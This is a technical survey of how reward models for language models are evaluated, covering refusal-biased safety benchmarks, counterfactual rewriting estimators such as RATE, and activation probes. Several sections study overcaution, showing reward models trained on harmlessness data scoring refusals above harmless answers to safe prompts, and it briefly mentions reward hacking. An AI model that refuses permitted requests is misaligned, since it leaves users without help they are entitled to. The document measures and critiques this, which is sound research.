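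RewardBench 2 has six domains, and the source of the labels varies by domain. Small programs check whether a response obeys an instruction such as avoiding the letter "u". The researchers checked every maths and safety item by hand. For factuality, two language models had to agree on which response was accurate. In the domain that tests whether answers stay on topic, the label depends on how the researchers generated the response, and they verified that method but did not check every item. The last domain contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether the reward scores every right answer above the wrong ones without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

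Each item in the safety domain contains one response that declines the request and three that comply, and declining is always right. A rule that always picked the refusal would score close to 100%, so the domain can't distinguish a reward for harmlessness from a reward for refusing. Movva and colleagues used these questions in their label-swapping experiment, so the higher accuracy after the swap shows that the model came to prefer refusals more often, but not that it learned which requests to refuse.

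RM-Bench has 284 harmful prompts and 157 that only sound harmful, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. It weights the two groups equally, so a reward that always favours refusals scores 50%. But GPT-4o wrote the refusals to the harmful prompts and an uncensored version of Llama wrote the harmful replies, so a reward could pick the right response to those prompts by detecting GPT-4o's writing style.

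### Reward models trained on only part of the data

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, tested reward models whose training data they had chosen themselves. They used HH-RLHF, which had over 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026. They trained some models on only the helpful part of the dataset, some on only the harmless part, and some on both. For each of these, they used three sizes of GPT-2 and three sizes of SmolLM2, with three random seeds per size, for a total of 54 reward models. The largest has only 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for the Skywork models.

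The table gives average accuracy on some of their tasks. The first five come from the original RewardBench. The XSTest prompts come from the set Chehbouni and colleagues used to measure refusals. AlpacaEval Easy compares GPT-4 Turbo's answers to ordinary requests with those of a much weaker model, and LLMBar Neighbor contains pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing.

| Task (items, chance level) | Harmless part only | Helpful part only | Both parts |
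|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, should refuse (154, 50%) | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, should answer (250, 50%) | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| Dangerous requests, should refuse (100, 50%) | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| AlpacaEval Easy (100, 50%) | 17.8% | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| LLMBar Neighbor (134, 50%) | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% |
| RewardBench 2 safety (450, 25%) | 69.7% | 11.1% | 33.4% |

The models trained only on the harmless part were right on 98.7% of the XSTest prompts that should be refused and 5.8% of those that should be answered. Choosing at random would get about half of the safe prompts right, so 5.8% indicates a strong preference for refusing them. The pattern held for all six language models. Results on RM-Bench's safety prompts were similar, at 97.4% and 11.6%. Chance there is 50% by RM-Bench's own scoring, but it would be lower if the task were to pick one response out of several, as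 Tanwar and Atanasova's description suggests.

Accuracy on held-back comparisons did not reveal this. The harmless-only models scored 70% to 74% on comparisons from their own part of the dataset, similar to the 69% to 75% that the helpful-only models scored on theirs.

The XSTest results are easier to interpret as the share of prompts on which each reward model scores the refusal higher. Harmless-only models did so on 98.7% of unsafe prompts and 94.2% of safe ones, and helpful-only models on 11.5% and 8.6%. Only the models trained on both parts showed a large gap between unsafe and safe prompts, at 86.1% and 36.1%.

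Tanwar and Atanasova instead emphasise that, on most tasks, models trained on both parts did worse than the better of the two specialists. They take this as evidence that the two objectives interfere with each other, partly through neurons that both use. They may be right, but a model that nearly always refuses gets almost full marks on the "should refuse" task without understanding the request. If the two XSTest tasks count equally, the harmless-only models score 52%, the helpful-only models 51% and the models trained on both parts 75%.

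Their measure of "retention" has the same weakness. The models trained on both parts got an average of 62% of the safety items right among those that at least one specialist got right, which Tanwar and Atanasova consider low. But if one specialist nearly always refuses and the other nearly always answers, one of them will be right on almost any item. Retention is then close to ordinary accuracy, and these models' average accuracy on the safety tasks was 61%.

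### Whether the harmless-only models learned refusal or harmlessness

These models may have learned to favour refusals and still be good at judging how harmful a reply is. Crowdworkers wrote the prompts in the harmless part of the data to provoke bad behaviour, so there were few innocent requests for which a helpful answer should beat a refusal. A model could reduce its loss by adding a fixed bonus for refusing, and learning which requests deserved a refusal would have helped little. This is a case of the problem Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe, in which some combinations of features never occur in the data.

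Results from the models trained on both parts support this explanation. Adding the helpful part, which contains many ordinary requests, reduced the preference for refusing safe prompts from 94% to 36%, while the preference for refusing unsafe prompts fell only from 99% to 86%.

The "should answer" task is also a questionable test of harmlessness. Explaining how to kill an enemy in a video game is harmless, and so is refusing to explain it. A perfect judge of harmlessness alone would have no reason to prefer the explanation, and might lean towards the refusal out of caution. The explanation is better because it is helpful, and the harmless part of the data was not meant to teach helpfulness. So the 5.8% shows that these rewards tend to score refusals higher even when answering is harmless, but it is weak evidence that they can't distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones.

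Better evidence would come from pairs in which refusal wording doesn't identify the less harmful reply. For example, two replies to a question about burglary could both answer it, one vaguely and one in useful detail. Or one reply could apologise and then give the instructions, while the other changes the subject without apologising. A reward for refusal wording would prefer the reply that apologises. The safety tasks in this study all compare a refusal with an answer, so they can't show whether the reward tracks harm or refusal wording. Bai and colleagues' favourable result on Bot Adversarial Dialogues is stronger evidence, because that test isn't built on such pairs.

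The chat results suggest that the harmless-only models learned something broader than a preference for refusals. On AlpacaEval Easy, they gave the much weaker model's answer the higher score more than four times out of five. The requests are ordinary, so refusals are unlikely to explain this. The models may have learned to score full, engaged answers lower in general, which would fit Chehbouni and colleagues' finding that nearly half of the preferred replies in the harmless part failed to answer.

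The same tendency to score appealing answers low could explain why the harmless-only models scored 74.3% on LLMBar Neighbor, since a reward with that tendency will be right whenever the appealing answer is the wrong one. Tanwar and Atanasova instead conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward more robust to answers that only seem helpful. The harmless-only and helpful-only models have nearly opposite scores on these tasks, with 18% and 87% on AlpacaEval Easy and 74% and 23% on LLMBar Neighbor. They would produce this pattern if they had learned the same preference with opposite signs. A high score on pairs where the attribute and its correlate conflict is therefore convincing evidence that the reward tracks the attribute only if the reward also does well on pairs where the two agree.

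Model size probably isn't the main cause of the XSTest failure. The largest harmless-only models scored 99.8% and 4.4%, no better balanced than the smaller ones. Liu, Yao and colleagues tested a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on 60,000 HH-RLHF comparisons. It was right on 89.0% of RM-Bench's harmful prompts and 65.5% of the safe ones, an imbalance similar to that of the small models trained on both parts. The 2024 Skywork model, trained on other data, scored 98.3% and 93.1%. So explicit reward models can learn to do well on both kinds of prompt, and the training data seem to matter more than size.

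### Testing the test

A benchmark may contain shortcuts that its builders didn't notice. One way to find them is to train a simple classifier using only style features and check how well it predicts the labels. If it does much better than chance, a reward could do equally well without tracking the attribute.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes such a check of its benchmark, which tests whether a reward is higher for answers that suit a particular person. Gemini-3-Flash wrote a chosen answer that met the person's criteria and a rejected answer that avoided them. Human raters gave the chosen answers about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the criteria and the rejected ones about 1.5. They rated both kinds highly for general quality, but the rejected answers scored somewhat lower. In one domain, for example, the rejected answers scored 4.3 for helpfulness and the chosen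 ones 4.97.

Ma and colleagues trained two style-only classifiers on 80% of the users' items and tested them on the rest. One used how often each of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", occurred in an answer. The other used five measurements: answer length, average sentence length, variety of vocabulary, amount of punctuation and number of sentences. Their accuracy was between 61% and 65% in each of the benchmark's three domains. Ma and colleagues conclude that style alone can't reliably separate the answers.

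Style still carries some information about the labels, because the classifiers beat the 50% expected by chance. Of the 17 off-the-shelf reward models, 15 averaged between 64% and 71%, only slightly more than the classifiers. These reward models had no information about the person, so something else must explain why they beat chance. Ma and colleagues suggest that people's individual criteria overlap with what makes an answer good in general, but style could account for part of the reward models' advantage over chance. However, the classifiers learned from the benchmark's own labels and the reward models didn't, so the classifiers' accuracy shows how much a reward could gain from style, not how much any reward did gain. A more direct check would be to use the classifier as the correlate and measure each reward's accuracy on the pairs the classifier gets wrong.

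Ma and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase every answer, changing the vocabulary and sentence structure but keeping the meaning. If the rewards depended on particular phrases, their accuracy should fall. For six reward models, it changed by at most 2.1 points. This is useful evidence against reliance on exact wording, though paraphrasing may well leave length and organisation much the same. For two of the six models, accuracy on the original answers was about 6 points lower in this check than in the main results, an unexplained difference larger than any that paraphrasing produced.

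The same idea is easy to apply to safety benchmarks. A classifier that only looks for phrases like "I can't help with that" would probably get most of RewardBench 2's safety items right. On XSTest, it would do very well on one group of prompts and very badly on the other, much like the harmless-only reward models.

### When labellers share the annotators' biases

Held-out labels are independent of the training comparisons in that they were made separately, but the people or models who made them may share the training annotators' habits. If both groups mistake confident writing for accuracy, a reward that learned this mistake will agree with the labels.

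The concern is greater when language models do the labelling. Gehrmann asked models to judge whether a summary was supported by its source article. Two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed only 73% of the time. The models he tested matched the human labels only 70% to 74% of the time. He infers that the two reasoning models rely on similar features of the text. Agreement between two AI judges is therefore weaker evidence that a label is correct than it seems.

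RewardBench 2's factuality scores may favour reward models trained on GPT-4o's judgements, because GPT-4o also labelled the responses in that domain. Malik and colleagues dropped the roughly 30% of items on which Claude Sonnet 3.7 disagreed with GPT-4o, but this would remove only the errors that the two models don't share. They trained reward models on two collections of preferences, one of which, the Tulu mix, consists of GPT-4o's judgements. On each of five base models, training on the Tulu mix gave factuality scores 8 to 13 points higher than training on the other collection. The Tulu data may teach factuality better, but some of the advantage could come from having the same judge in training and testing.

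Shared bias makes the test less sensitive, but ruins it only if the bias is strong. Suppose length misleads the labellers on 20% of the conflicting pairs. A reward that follows the attribute perfectly will then score 80% on those pairs, and one that follows only length will score 20%, so the two are still easy to tell apart. They become indistinguishable when length misleads the labellers half the time. Testers can estimate how often labellers are misled by having experts carefully relabel a sample of conflicting pairs. Narrow questions also help, because labellers' answers depend less on taste when they are asked whether a reply contains working instructions for picking a lock than when they are asked whether it is good. For some attributes a program can supply the label, as with RM-Bench's unit tests, but no program can do this for harmlessness in general.

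Some disagreements about labels reflect different policies rather than errors. Gehrmann argues that what a model should refuse depends on the application and the developer's policies, and he doubts that general-purpose reward benchmarks are useful for such judgements. Malik and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by leaving out several disputed categories of request, but one of their safety items is a request for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, with refusal labelled as the right response. A developer might reasonably want a model to give the instructions along with hygiene advice, and a reward that had learned this policy correctly could be marked wrong on this item.

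## Changing one attribute at a time

Harmless replies may get higher rewards than harmful ones because they are harmless, or because they differ in some other way. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tester who wants to know how a reward responds to positive sentiment. The tester subtracts the average reward for negative responses from the average for positive ones. If the negative responses also contain more typos, the difference includes the effect of the typos. The difference may be large even if sentiment has no effect on the reward, and collecting more responses from the same source won't correct it.

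Testers can balance the set only for features they have thought of, such as typos. Reber and colleagues propose using counterfactual pairs instead. The two responses in a perfect pair match on everything except the attribute, including features nobody thought to measure, so any difference in reward must come from the attribute.

### Treatment effects

Let W be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it lacks it, and let Y(1) and Y(0) be the two versions in a perfect counterfactual pair. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the treatment effect over the whole audit distribution:

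ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

Testers can also take this average over part of the audit distribution. The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) covers only responses that already have the attribute, and the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) covers only those that lack it. For harmlessness, the ATT is the average reward that harmless responses would lose if made harmful, and the ATU is the average reward that harmful responses would gain if made harmless.

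Reber and colleagues see no reason to expect an attribute to have the same average effect on responses that have it as on responses that lack it. Suppose adding a dangerous line to a good reply lowers its reward by 3 points, but removing such a line from a confused reply raises its reward by only 0.5. The average treatment effect (ATE) of harmlessness is then 2.5 if 80% of the responses are harmless and 1.0 if 20% are, even though the reward model is the same in both cases.

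### Three estimators

A dataset contains only one version of each response, so nobody can observe a treatment effect directly. The naive estimate compares different responses:

τ_naive = (average reward where W = 1) − (average reward where W = 0)

The other two estimators use a language model to create the missing version. Write Re(y, w) for a rewrite of response y that sets the attribute to w. Leaving out the prompt, the difference for each response is:

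| Estimator | Response has the attribute | Response lacks the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) |
| RATE (double rewrite) | R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

Averaging the middle column estimates the ATT, averaging the last column estimates the ATU, and averaging over all responses estimates the ATE.

A single rewrite is not enough, because a language model can change more than it was told to. GPT-4o, which Reber and colleagues used, nearly always corrects typos as well, so comparing an original with its rewrite also compares uncorrected text with corrected text. RATE therefore rewrites the text a second time to restore the attribute, and compares the two rewrites.

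In a worked example of RATE, the attribute is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect the reward. The original review starts with "It", has typos in about 30% of its words and scores −7.6. GPT-4o rewrites it to start with "Great" but also fixes the typos, and the score rises to −5.6. The second rewrite starts with "It" again, has no typos, and also scores −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, so starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by two points. RATE compares the two rewrites instead, which gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

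### What the second rewrite assumes

Reber and colleagues prove that, under two main assumptions, RATE is correct on average and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of responses n grows. They divide the features of a response into the attribute W, features Z that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and features ξ that it may change, such as typos. The first assumption is that rewriting produces the same distribution of ξ in both directions. The second is that ξ makes a separate, additive contribution to the reward:

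R = R_WZ(x, W, Z) + R_ξ(x, ξ)

For a response that has the attribute, the expected RATE difference is then

[R_WZ(x, 1, Z) + E R_ξ] − [R_WZ(x, 0, Z) + E R_ξ] = R_WZ(x, 1, Z) − R_WZ(x, 0, Z)

The first assumption makes the two error terms equal, so they cancel. Under the second, the remainder is also the effect of the attribute in the original response, with its typos uncorrected.

The first assumption could easily fail for harmlessness. Suppose a reward gives one point for an apology and nothing for harmlessness, and the rewriter adds an apology to 80% of the replies it makes harmless and to none of those it makes harmful. RATE then estimates the effect of harmlessness as 0.8 when the true effect is zero, however many responses the testers use.

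The second assumption fails if the attribute matters more in some texts than in others. Suppose harmlessness adds 2 points to a reply without typos and nothing to one full of them, and half of the replies are full of typos. The true ATE is 1. If the rewriter fixes every typo, RATE's estimate is 2, which is correct for clean text but not for this dataset.

The proof also assumes that the errors of the first and second rewrites come from the same distribution, so it does not cover errors that accumulate. If the second rewrite polishes the text further and adds another 0.3 points, the estimated ATT is 0.3 too high and the estimated ATU is 0.3 too low. These errors cancel in the ATE only if the dataset has equal numbers of responses with and without the attribute.

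The first rewrite can also destroy content that the second can't restore. One of the published samples is a helpful summary of treatments for anxiety, which the reward model ArmoRM scored 0.164. The unhelpful version, "There are pills and talking", scored 0.047. When GPT-4o had to make this version helpful again, it asked the user for more details, and that response scored 0.040. The single-rewrite difference is 0.117 and the RATE difference is −0.007, but the RATE pair no longer contains a helpful response. Across the seven of eight helpfulness samples that started out helpful, the single-rewrite difference averages 0.038 and the RATE difference averages almost exactly zero. Seven responses are far too few for an estimate, but the pattern suggests that RATE may understate the effect of attributes that depend on detailed content.

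### Validation experiments

To compare the estimators, Reber and colleagues altered real datasets so that the attribute became increasingly correlated with something else. A true treatment effect should stay about the same as this correlation grows.

The first experiment added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel. As the share of misspelt words rose, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

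In the second experiment, a sentiment classifier replaced the reward model, and the attribute was length, which should have little effect on sentiment. The mix of reviews ranged from half of the positive and half of the negative reviews being long to all the positive ones being long and all the negative ones short. The naive estimate changed greatly across this range. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation between length and sentiment grew, while RATE's did not.

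The third experiment measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores while making helpful responses increasingly complex. The naive estimate rose, but both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, with RATE's slightly steadier.

These results are good evidence that RATE avoids false effects when the off-target changes are things like typos, but weaker evidence that it measures real effects accurately. The expected effect was zero in the first two experiments and unknown in the third, so a method that always gave small, stable estimates would have passed all three.

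### Results on real reward models

Reber and colleagues then tested three leading reward models on film reviews, answers from a question forum and a dataset of rated assistant responses. The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They conclude that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. Long answers in natural data tend to be better in other ways too, so the naive estimate of length's effect also includes the effects of those other qualities.

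OffsetBias, one of the three models, was designed to correct several faults of another, FsfairX, including a preference for length. By RATE's estimate, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and OffsetBias may have begun to penalise complexity.

In one sample from the forum data, a short list of the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134, a longer rewrite scored 0.174, and that rewrite shortened again scored 0.163. The estimated effect of length is 0.040 when the longer rewrite is compared with the original, but 0.010 when it is compared with the shortened rewrite. Some of this drop is the intended correction, because the original was a hasty forum post and both rewrites are tidy. But the shortened rewrite still explains the first advantage in more words than the original did. If "shortened" rewrites often stay longer than the originals, RATE compares long answers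 with medium ones and understates the effect. The finding that naive estimates exaggerate length bias is therefore well supported, but the size of the remaining bias is less certain.

The meaning of the result also depends on the instruction given to GPT-4o, which was to make answers longer and change nothing else. That is closer to padding answers than to adding useful detail. A reward could stay the same when an answer is padded and still rise when useful detail is added.

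### Editing features that should not matter

A reward that tracks its intended attribute should also stay the same when only a correlate changes. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, test this while the reward model is still in training. They edit the surface of the chosen response and leave the rejected one alone. Write y_cf for the edited response. The margin, which is the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, is m before the edit and m_cf after it:

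m = R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)

m_cf = R(x, y_cf) − R(x, y⁻)

They record the margin change, Δ = |m − m_cf|, and whether the preference flips, which happens when m_cf is below zero. Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.5, and removing the chosen response's headings and bullet points lowers its score to 1.3. The margin goes from m = 0.5 to m_cf = −0.2, so Δ is 0.7 and the preference flips.

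The rejected response's score cancels out of Δ, so Δ is the size of the change in the chosen response's reward. Unlike a treatment effect, Δ ignores the direction of the change. If removing the formatting raises half of the scores by one point and lowers the other half by one point, the treatment effect of formatting is zero but the average Δ is 1. Δ is therefore better for detecting erratic changes, which can cancel out in a treatment effect, but a treatment effect is better for detecting a consistent bias.

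A pair's sensitivity s is its average Δ over several edits, plus a penalty for flips. Each pair has a weight of 1 − s in the Bradley–Terry loss, with a minimum of 0.1, so the model learns less from pairs whose outcome seems to depend on presentation.

The edits come from fixed rules, because a language model would also polish the text without being asked. The rules strip formatting, cut repetition and replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones. An edited chat or safety response must keep at least 55% of its original tokens (words or pieces of words), a code response 75% and a maths response 85%. Maths responses must also keep every number. Token overlap is a crude check on meaning, however. A warning that lost the word "not" would easily pass, and safety responses have the loosest threshold.

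On RM-Bench, the method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hard comparisons from 41.3% to 50.0%, and on safety questions from 80.5% to 88.7%. Accuracy on easy comparisons barely changed. An 8-billion-parameter model improved less, from 49.8% to 54.4% on hard comparisons and from 90.2% to 91.3% on safety. The smaller model only reached chance on the hard comparisons, so the method reduced its reliance on style without removing it.

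The timing of the sensitivity measurements also mattered. When Liu, Miao and colleagues computed the sensitivities once, before training, the smaller model's overall accuracy was 66.4%, below the 69.0% from ordinary training. When they updated the sensitivities throughout training, it was 73.1%. Reliance on a correlate therefore depends on the model and its stage of training as well as on the dataset, so someone reading only the comparisons can't fully predict it.

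### Adding and removing a proposed cause

The methods so far require testers to choose an attribute in advance. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model to propose causes. The language model is given two responses, along with which one a reward model scored higher, and suggests specific behaviours that might explain the difference, such as answering the question before giving any context.

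Each proposal m then goes through two tests. Another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response y^L and removes it from the higher-scoring response y^H. If the proposal is right, the first edit should raise the reward and the second should lower it:

Δ_add = R(y^L with m added) − R(y^L) > 0

Δ_remove = R(y^H with m removed) − R(y^H) < 0

Requiring a proposal to pass both tests gives some of the protection of a double rewrite. Suppose the behaviour is worth τ points and the rewriter's unrequested changes add b points to any text. Then Δ_add is τ + b and Δ_remove is −τ + b. A proposal whose score changes came only from polishing could pass the first test but would fail the second, and a proposal passes both only if τ is greater than |b|. If the behaviour is worth the same in both responses, half the difference between Δ_add and Δ_remove is τ.

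One published example shows why a single test can mislead. A user asks why waves are always on land, and the proposed behaviour is asking which kind of wave they mean. Adding such a question to the weaker answer raised its reward by 2.47, but removing one from the stronger answer lowered its reward by only 0.31. The added question replaced an irrelevant one about waves on the moon, and removing that probably improved the answer too.

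He and colleagues compared their system with explanations from GPT-4o and with an earlier method. The earlier method, from *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024), edits responses along 15 attributes chosen in advance. The table shows results for FsfairX on 300 new pairs, with three proposals per pair. The last column shows how often a language model could tell from the proposal alone which response had scored higher.

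| Source of the proposal | Passed adding | Passed removing | Passed both | Identified the higher-scoring response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' attributes | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| RewardExplainer (4 billion parameters) | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% | 91.6% |

Even the best system's proposals passed both tests less than half the time, although they identified the winning response more than nine times out of ten. So a description can fit the winning response very well without naming anything that affects the reward. The naive estimate has the same weakness, since an attribute can correlate with the reward without affecting it.

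Passing both tests is also fairly easy, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. Edits that moved rewards up or down at random would pass each test half the time and both a quarter of the time. He and colleagues also trained their system on proposals that had passed these tests, so it may have learned to suggest behaviours that are easy to edit as well as true causes.

Before each edit, a language model found short phrases that showed the behaviour, and the rewriter used them to guide its edits. Two models then rated how well the edits changed only the intended behaviour on 50 pairs, and their average ratings were between 9.2 and 9.6 out of 10. One of these models had also written the edits, but the other's ratings were almost as high. Without the phrases, the ratings for removing a behaviour fell to about 8. The ratings describe how the text looks to a reader, and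 a small flaw in the text could still have a large effect on the reward.

As a further test, He and colleagues added suspicious behaviours, such as padding, to rejected responses and trained three reward models on the edited data. Accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose by 1.0 to 8.5 points. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data produced most of the gain for two models and more than half for the third. The targeted examples added 0.4 to 3.1 points beyond that. This suggests that the system finds some real faults but that correcting them has a modest effect.

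### Why harmlessness is harder to edit than sentiment

Sentiment often depends on a few words. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes a system that turns a positive product review negative by changing "lasts all day" to "drains quickly" and leaving the surrounding text unchanged. A dangerous reply usually can't be made harmless this way, because the dangerous instructions may be most of the reply, and replacing them changes the content. The replacement is often a refusal, which also tends to be shorter and to have a different tone.

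Rewriters sometimes change attributes other than the target, even when the target is sentiment. In one of Reber and colleagues' samples, the original reply apologises and asks what the user means by "task rabbit". GPT-4o was told to make the reply more positive and wrote a cheerful explanation of the Task Rabbit service. The new reply answered the user, which the original had not, and the reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108. The second rewrite, which was supposed to make the reply negative again, kept the explanation and scored 0.094.

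Some replies have no clear value of the attribute. Reber and colleagues found that neutral questions in HH-RLHF had no sentiment to reverse. In a question about folding clothes "so that they're always the same size", the rewrite changed the ending to "annoyingly the same size". Harmlessness has the same problem, since a soup recipe has no harmful version that is otherwise the same.

Harmlessness can also mean different things. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) separates withholding dangerous knowledge from avoiding offensive or biased language, which a model may produce even when the user means no harm. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model can respond to one and not the other. They tested three small reward models on the harmless part of HH-RLHF, and only one, v2, had trained on that data. Making v2's preferred responses more harmful often reversed its preference, which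 the researchers take as a sign that their method works.

But v2 was about as sensitive to edits that made an evasive reply answer the question, so its sensitivity to "harmful" edits may partly have been sensitivity to answering. The instructions for the edits make this hard to rule out. They describe harmlessness as whether a response is "relevant to" unsafe, immoral or illegal behaviour, which would also cover a refusal that explains why dog fighting is illegal. The rewriter also had to make the response worse overall, not only more harmful.

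A much smaller edit gave a clearer result. Jiang and colleagues inserted the words "the hell" into 110 evasive replies, such as "What do you mean?". The v2 model scored the rude version higher 56% of the time, even though it had been trained on harmlessness data. Another small model without that training did so 51% of the time, and Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 did so 15% of the time.

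### Writing and checking a harmlessness edit

One solution is to vary the content and the refusal wording separately. Suppose a user asks how to copy a classmate's answers in tomorrow's exam. A harmful reply might be "Sit a row behind them, off to one side, where you can see their page." A harmless one might be "Sit down with them tonight and go over the topics that you both find hard." Both have 15 words, a friendly tone and no refusal. Adding "I'm sorry, I can't help with cheating" to the start of each gives four versions. The table shows how a reward that mostly follows refusal wording might score them.

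| Invented rewards | Advice on copying | Advice on studying |
|---|---|---|
| No apology | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Apology first | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Safety benchmarks usually compare a harmful answer without an apology to a harmless refusal with one. Here the two differ by 2.5 points, and the four versions show that 0.5 comes from the harmless content and 2.0 from the apology. A tester who compared only those two might attribute the whole difference to harmlessness. Scoring all four would also reveal an interaction, such as a reward that penalises harmful content only when there is no apology. The same design could show whether Tanwar and Atanasova's harmless-only models learned to recognise harm or only refusal wording.

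*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports evidence that the parts of a refusal can have separate effects. Each refusal in its training data consisted of a refusal statement and an explanation. Replacing the stock statement with 15 different phrasings, while keeping the explanations, made the trained models answer more of the safe questions that sound harmful. Models trained on the explanations alone answered even more of them, so the refusal statement had an effect beyond its exact wording. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) describes a similar approach for rewards rather than language models' answers, in which five reward models score five ways of responding to the same queries.

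Writing and checking such edits for a whole dataset takes several steps:

1. Testers decide which kind of harm they mean and define it in terms of what the reply would enable or whom it would insult, not its topic.
2. They find the words that do the harm and tell the rewriter to change only those, keeping the length, the tone and any refusal wording.
3. People who haven't seen the rewards judge how harmful each version is. The testers drop pairs in which the harm did not change.
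4. The testers measure everything that was supposed to stay the same. For refusal, they could use the five-point scale in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), which runs from a direct answer to a reply that lectures the user or ends the conversation.
5. They reverse each edit and compare the reward with the original's. A gap shows that rewriting changed something else that matters to the reward.

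The last step can't detect every problem. If the rewriter adds an apology whenever it makes a reply harmless and removes it whenever it makes a reply harmful, a harmless original with an apology will return to its old reward. The edit will look perfect even though it also changed the apology, so the fourth step has to measure refusal directly.

No edit will pass every check perfectly. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal counterfactual texts intractable and treats language-model rewrites as approximations. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to study biases in language-model judges, concludes that errors are tolerable if they are small compared with the intended change. For a reward, an error is small only if it has a small effect on the score. In the invented example, an apology of only a few words has four times the effect of the content.

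*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* also defines the ideal edit differently from Reber and colleagues, allowing other features to change if the attribute causes them to. If removing dangerous instructions naturally makes a reply shorter, the shortening counts as part of the effect. That definition suits a developer who wants to know what reward typical harmless replies will get, but not one who wants to know whether the reward tracks harmlessness or brevity, because it doesn't separate their effects.

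Helpfulness is the hardest attribute to hold constant, since advice on studying doesn't help a user who asked how to cheat in an exam. Testers can avoid this problem by starting from an innocent question. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the user asks for advice about school exams, and the harmful edit encourages cheating. Both versions answer the question, and neither refuses. But such pairs don't cover harmful requests, which make up most of the harmless part of HH-RLHF. For those requests, the harmful reply is usually more helpful to the user. A reward that tracked only this kind of helpfulness would fall when the reply became harmless. If the reward rises instead, while refusal wording, tone and length stay the same, helpfulness can't explain the increase.

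## Looking inside the network

Benchmarks and edited pairs both test a reward on a fixed set of texts, but a model optimised against the reward will later produce texts outside that set. The internals of an explicit reward model can provide evidence about how it will score those texts too. Its score is the weighted sum u · h of the final activations h, so any change that moves h by v moves the score by u · v, whatever the prompt. A researcher who knew which direction in the activations represented harmlessness and which represented apologies could calculate how much each affects the score without collecting another response.

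Reward models are in some ways easier to study like this than ordinary language models. Their output is a single number rather than a probability for each of 50,000 or so tokens, and their weights fix u, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *reward-lens*, a software library for this purpose. The hard part is finding the direction for an attribute and showing that it means the same thing on new text.

### Fitting a probe and removing a direction

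To fit a probe, researchers run labelled responses through the reward model and record the activations h, usually at the last token. The simplest probe is the difference-of-means direction. Write h̄₊ for the average activations of responses with the attribute and h̄₋ for the average of those without it:

p = (h̄₊ − h̄₋) / ‖h̄₊ − h̄₋‖

Dividing by the length of the difference gives p a length of one, so the dot product p · h measures how far a response lies in the direction of p.

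To test whether the score depends on the direction, researchers remove it by projection:

h_null = h − α(p · h)p

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component of h along p. The score changes by −α(p · h)(u · p), which is zero for every response if u and p are perpendicular. If α = 1 and u · p = 0.5, a response with p · h = 4 loses 2 points and one with p · h = 1 loses half a point, so their order may change.

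In the final layer, u · (h̄₊ − h̄₋) is the naive estimate of the attribute's effect on the reward, or a treatment effect if the responses are good counterfactual pairs. Any flaw in the examples therefore carries over to a final-layer difference of means. If the harmless examples apologise more often, p is partly a direction for apologies. Full projection also makes the average difference in reward on those same examples exactly zero by construction, so only other examples, and the effects on other attributes, can show whether the removal worked.

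A logistic regression can serve as the probe instead, but it estimates a slightly different direction. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that a difference of means estimates the direction in which activations move when the attribute changes, as long as other factors are controlled. A trained classifier is fitted to find the direction that best detects the attribute.

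An invented case with two activations shows why this matters. The first activation is a + n and the second is n, where a is the attribute and n is unrelated noise. The reward depends only on the second, so the attribute has no effect on it. The difference of means is (1, 0), which is perpendicular to u = (0, 1), so removing it leaves the reward unchanged, as it should. The best classifier subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel the noise, which gives the direction (1, −1). Removing that direction turns the second activation into n + a/2. The reward now changes with the attribute, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it did so before the removal.

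### Probing for feedback that the researchers already knew

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) tried to read what a model had learned from feedback, using a reward whose true values they knew. They trained three small language models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, to continue film reviews positively. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that human annotators had rated from −4 to +4. It was the sum of the ratings of the words in a text, divided by five and capped.

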